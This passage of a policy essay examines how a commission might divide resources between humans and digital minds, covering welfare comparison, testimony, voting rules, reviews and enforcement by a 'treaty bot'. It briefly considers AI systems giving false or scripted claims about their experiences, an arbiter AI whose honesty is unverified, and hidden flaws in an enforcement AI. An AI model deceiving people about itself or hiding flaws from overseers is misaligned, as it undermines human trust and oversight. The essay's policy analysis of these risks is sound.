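IPSA could benchmark MPs' pay against other jobs, but there is no agreed measure for comparing welfare across different kinds of mind. Economists usually infer the strength of a preference from choices, but choices only show how much a mind wants one thing compared with another. A mind would make exactly the same choices if all its preference scores were multiplied by 1,000, so its choices can't show whether it cares 1,000 times as much as a human.

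One response is to put every mind on the same scale, so that every mind's best experience counts the same, and so does every mind's worst. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person. A commenter on the forum post also pointed out that no scale can line up the best, worst and neutral points of two people if one's worst pain is 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure and the other's is 40 times.

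A commission that skipped these questions could make the gross errors that *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance* warns of, about which systems are digital minds and what they are likely to want. Asking the systems themselves would be of limited help. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected many digital minds to claim consciousness or demand legal protection. They also expected a minority of unconscious systems to make false claims and a minority of conscious ones to deny their experiences. A company could also train a billion systems to give scripted testimony, and California's commissioners struggled with a dozen scripted witnesses.

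Disclosure would be more useful here than in California's hearings, because a commission could require every company to reveal how it trained its systems to talk about their own experiences. The commission would also need to draw on developers' technical knowledge while keeping developers off the panel. Like Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations, it would need the power to demand documents, but that power would have to cover private laboratories.

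Bostrom and Shulman suggest that advanced AI could act as a neutral arbiter of disputed facts. Such an arbiter could plausibly count digital minds, check their running costs, or judge whether a company had broken a limit on copying them. People would first need to know that the arbiter was honest, and making an AI system reliably honest may require solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. Most people couldn't check the arbiter's honesty themselves, but they might each rely on an expert who had examined one system, and gain confidence if several independently verified systems gave the same answer.

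Bostrom and Shulman also propose agreeing on the method before anyone knows whose views it will support, a kind of veil-of-ignorance rule. This works better for facts than for values. How much one mind's pleasure should count against another's is partly a moral question, and Bostrom and Shulman expect AI answers on ethics to be especially contentious. The arbiter might also be a digital mind with its own stake in the outcome.

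### Votes and reviews

If humans and digital minds each had their own group of members, the commission could copy California's rule that a decision needs votes from every group. Neither side could then impose terms by outnumbering the other. Each group would need a fixed number of seats, because allocating seats by population would reward whoever made the most copies. For ordinary elections, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that somebody who duplicated themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates.

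Deadlock would be more dangerous than it is in redistricting. If a resource commission failed to agree, the existing distribution would stay in place. Humans would own nearly everything at the start, so, like New York's Democrats, they would have little to lose from stalling. Digital minds might be in the same position later if they came to hold most of the wealth. Michigan's ranking procedure would reduce the temptation to stall, but its last resort is a random draw among the plans. That is tolerable when the losers can run again under a new map in ten years, but it would be reckless if one of the plans left humans or digital minds with nothing.

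Ten years between reviews, as with the census, would probably be too long. If the digital population doubled every year, it would grow more than a thousandfold before the next review, and a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human would experience the wait as 10,000 years. The commission could instead review its terms whenever the digital population doubled or the science changed. The Regulatory Review suggests something similar for the personhood laws, none of which expires or provides for a scientific review. Under its proposal, legislators would have to renew such a law after ten years, or reconsider it if a body like the National Academies found that the understanding of AI minds had materially changed.

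Frequent reviews also limit the damage from deciding too early. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making many specific, permanent choices at the start, particularly changes that would remove people's wish to reverse them. A commission set up today might give billions of dollars to systems that feel nothing, or leave systems that suffer without any protection.

But a side that expects to grow weaker has good reason to want permanent terms. Humans may have far more bargaining power in the first negotiation than in the tenth. A compromise could make the floors for both sides very hard to change and leave the division of everything above them open to review. The floors could still be wrong, and the harder they are to change, the longer any mistake would last.

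### The last word and enforcement

Statewide votes and courts have helped to protect redistricting reforms from politicians, but neither protection would be easy to apply to a division of resources between humans and digital minds. Human voters and judges belong to one side of the dispute, and if digital minds could vote in proportion to their numbers, they might soon control the result.

Competition between countries could also undo the terms, much as the contest with Texas led Californians to pass Proposition 50. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected a few powerful countries, mainly the United States and China, to dominate the early production of digital minds. If one country guaranteed digital minds a generous minimum share of resources and another did not, companies could move their work to the cheaper country, and voters in the first might decide that fair terms were too expensive.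 An agreement between the main producing countries would reduce that pressure. All 25 of the interviewed experts who discussed international coordination among experts supported it.

Courts can enforce a ruling on district maps because the losing party obeys or the state makes it obey. A society of very capable digital minds might be able to ignore a human court. Bostrom and Shulman propose a "treaty bot", an AI system built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two sides that distrust each other could build it together in a form that both understand. This fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't detect. The less skilled side could instead design the bot and have the more skilled side inspect it, which removes that risk. But the less skilled side, which might well be the humans, would then have to be able to build a capable enough bot.

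They say that for many agreements, a treaty bot would have to be at least as capable as a human. It might then have interests of its own, and someone would have to decide whether it was a party to the agreement it enforced.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and pass it on to their successors. Many people would object to parents who engineered their children's genes to make them agree with a policy, but Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between that and designing digital minds. Parents can leave a child's inclinations to nature, while programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have hidden wishes that conflict with the engineered one, while designers might be able to build a digital mind without such conflicts.

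If digital minds are designed to agree to the terms, their agreement is weak evidence that the terms are fair. Bostrom and Shulman accept that engineered consent can't reliably protect AI systems, and that an unusually compliant system might make so many copies of itself that they form a huge exploited class. Persily had a similar but milder worry about appointed redistricting commissioners.

Permanent enforcement also conflicts with their warning about early choices, since a treaty bot would keep enforcing a share that turned out to be mistaken. It would be safer to give the bot narrower duties, such as protecting the floors, enforcing the limits on copying and making sure each review takes place. The two sides would still have to negotiate the shares, but neither could cancel the next negotiation.
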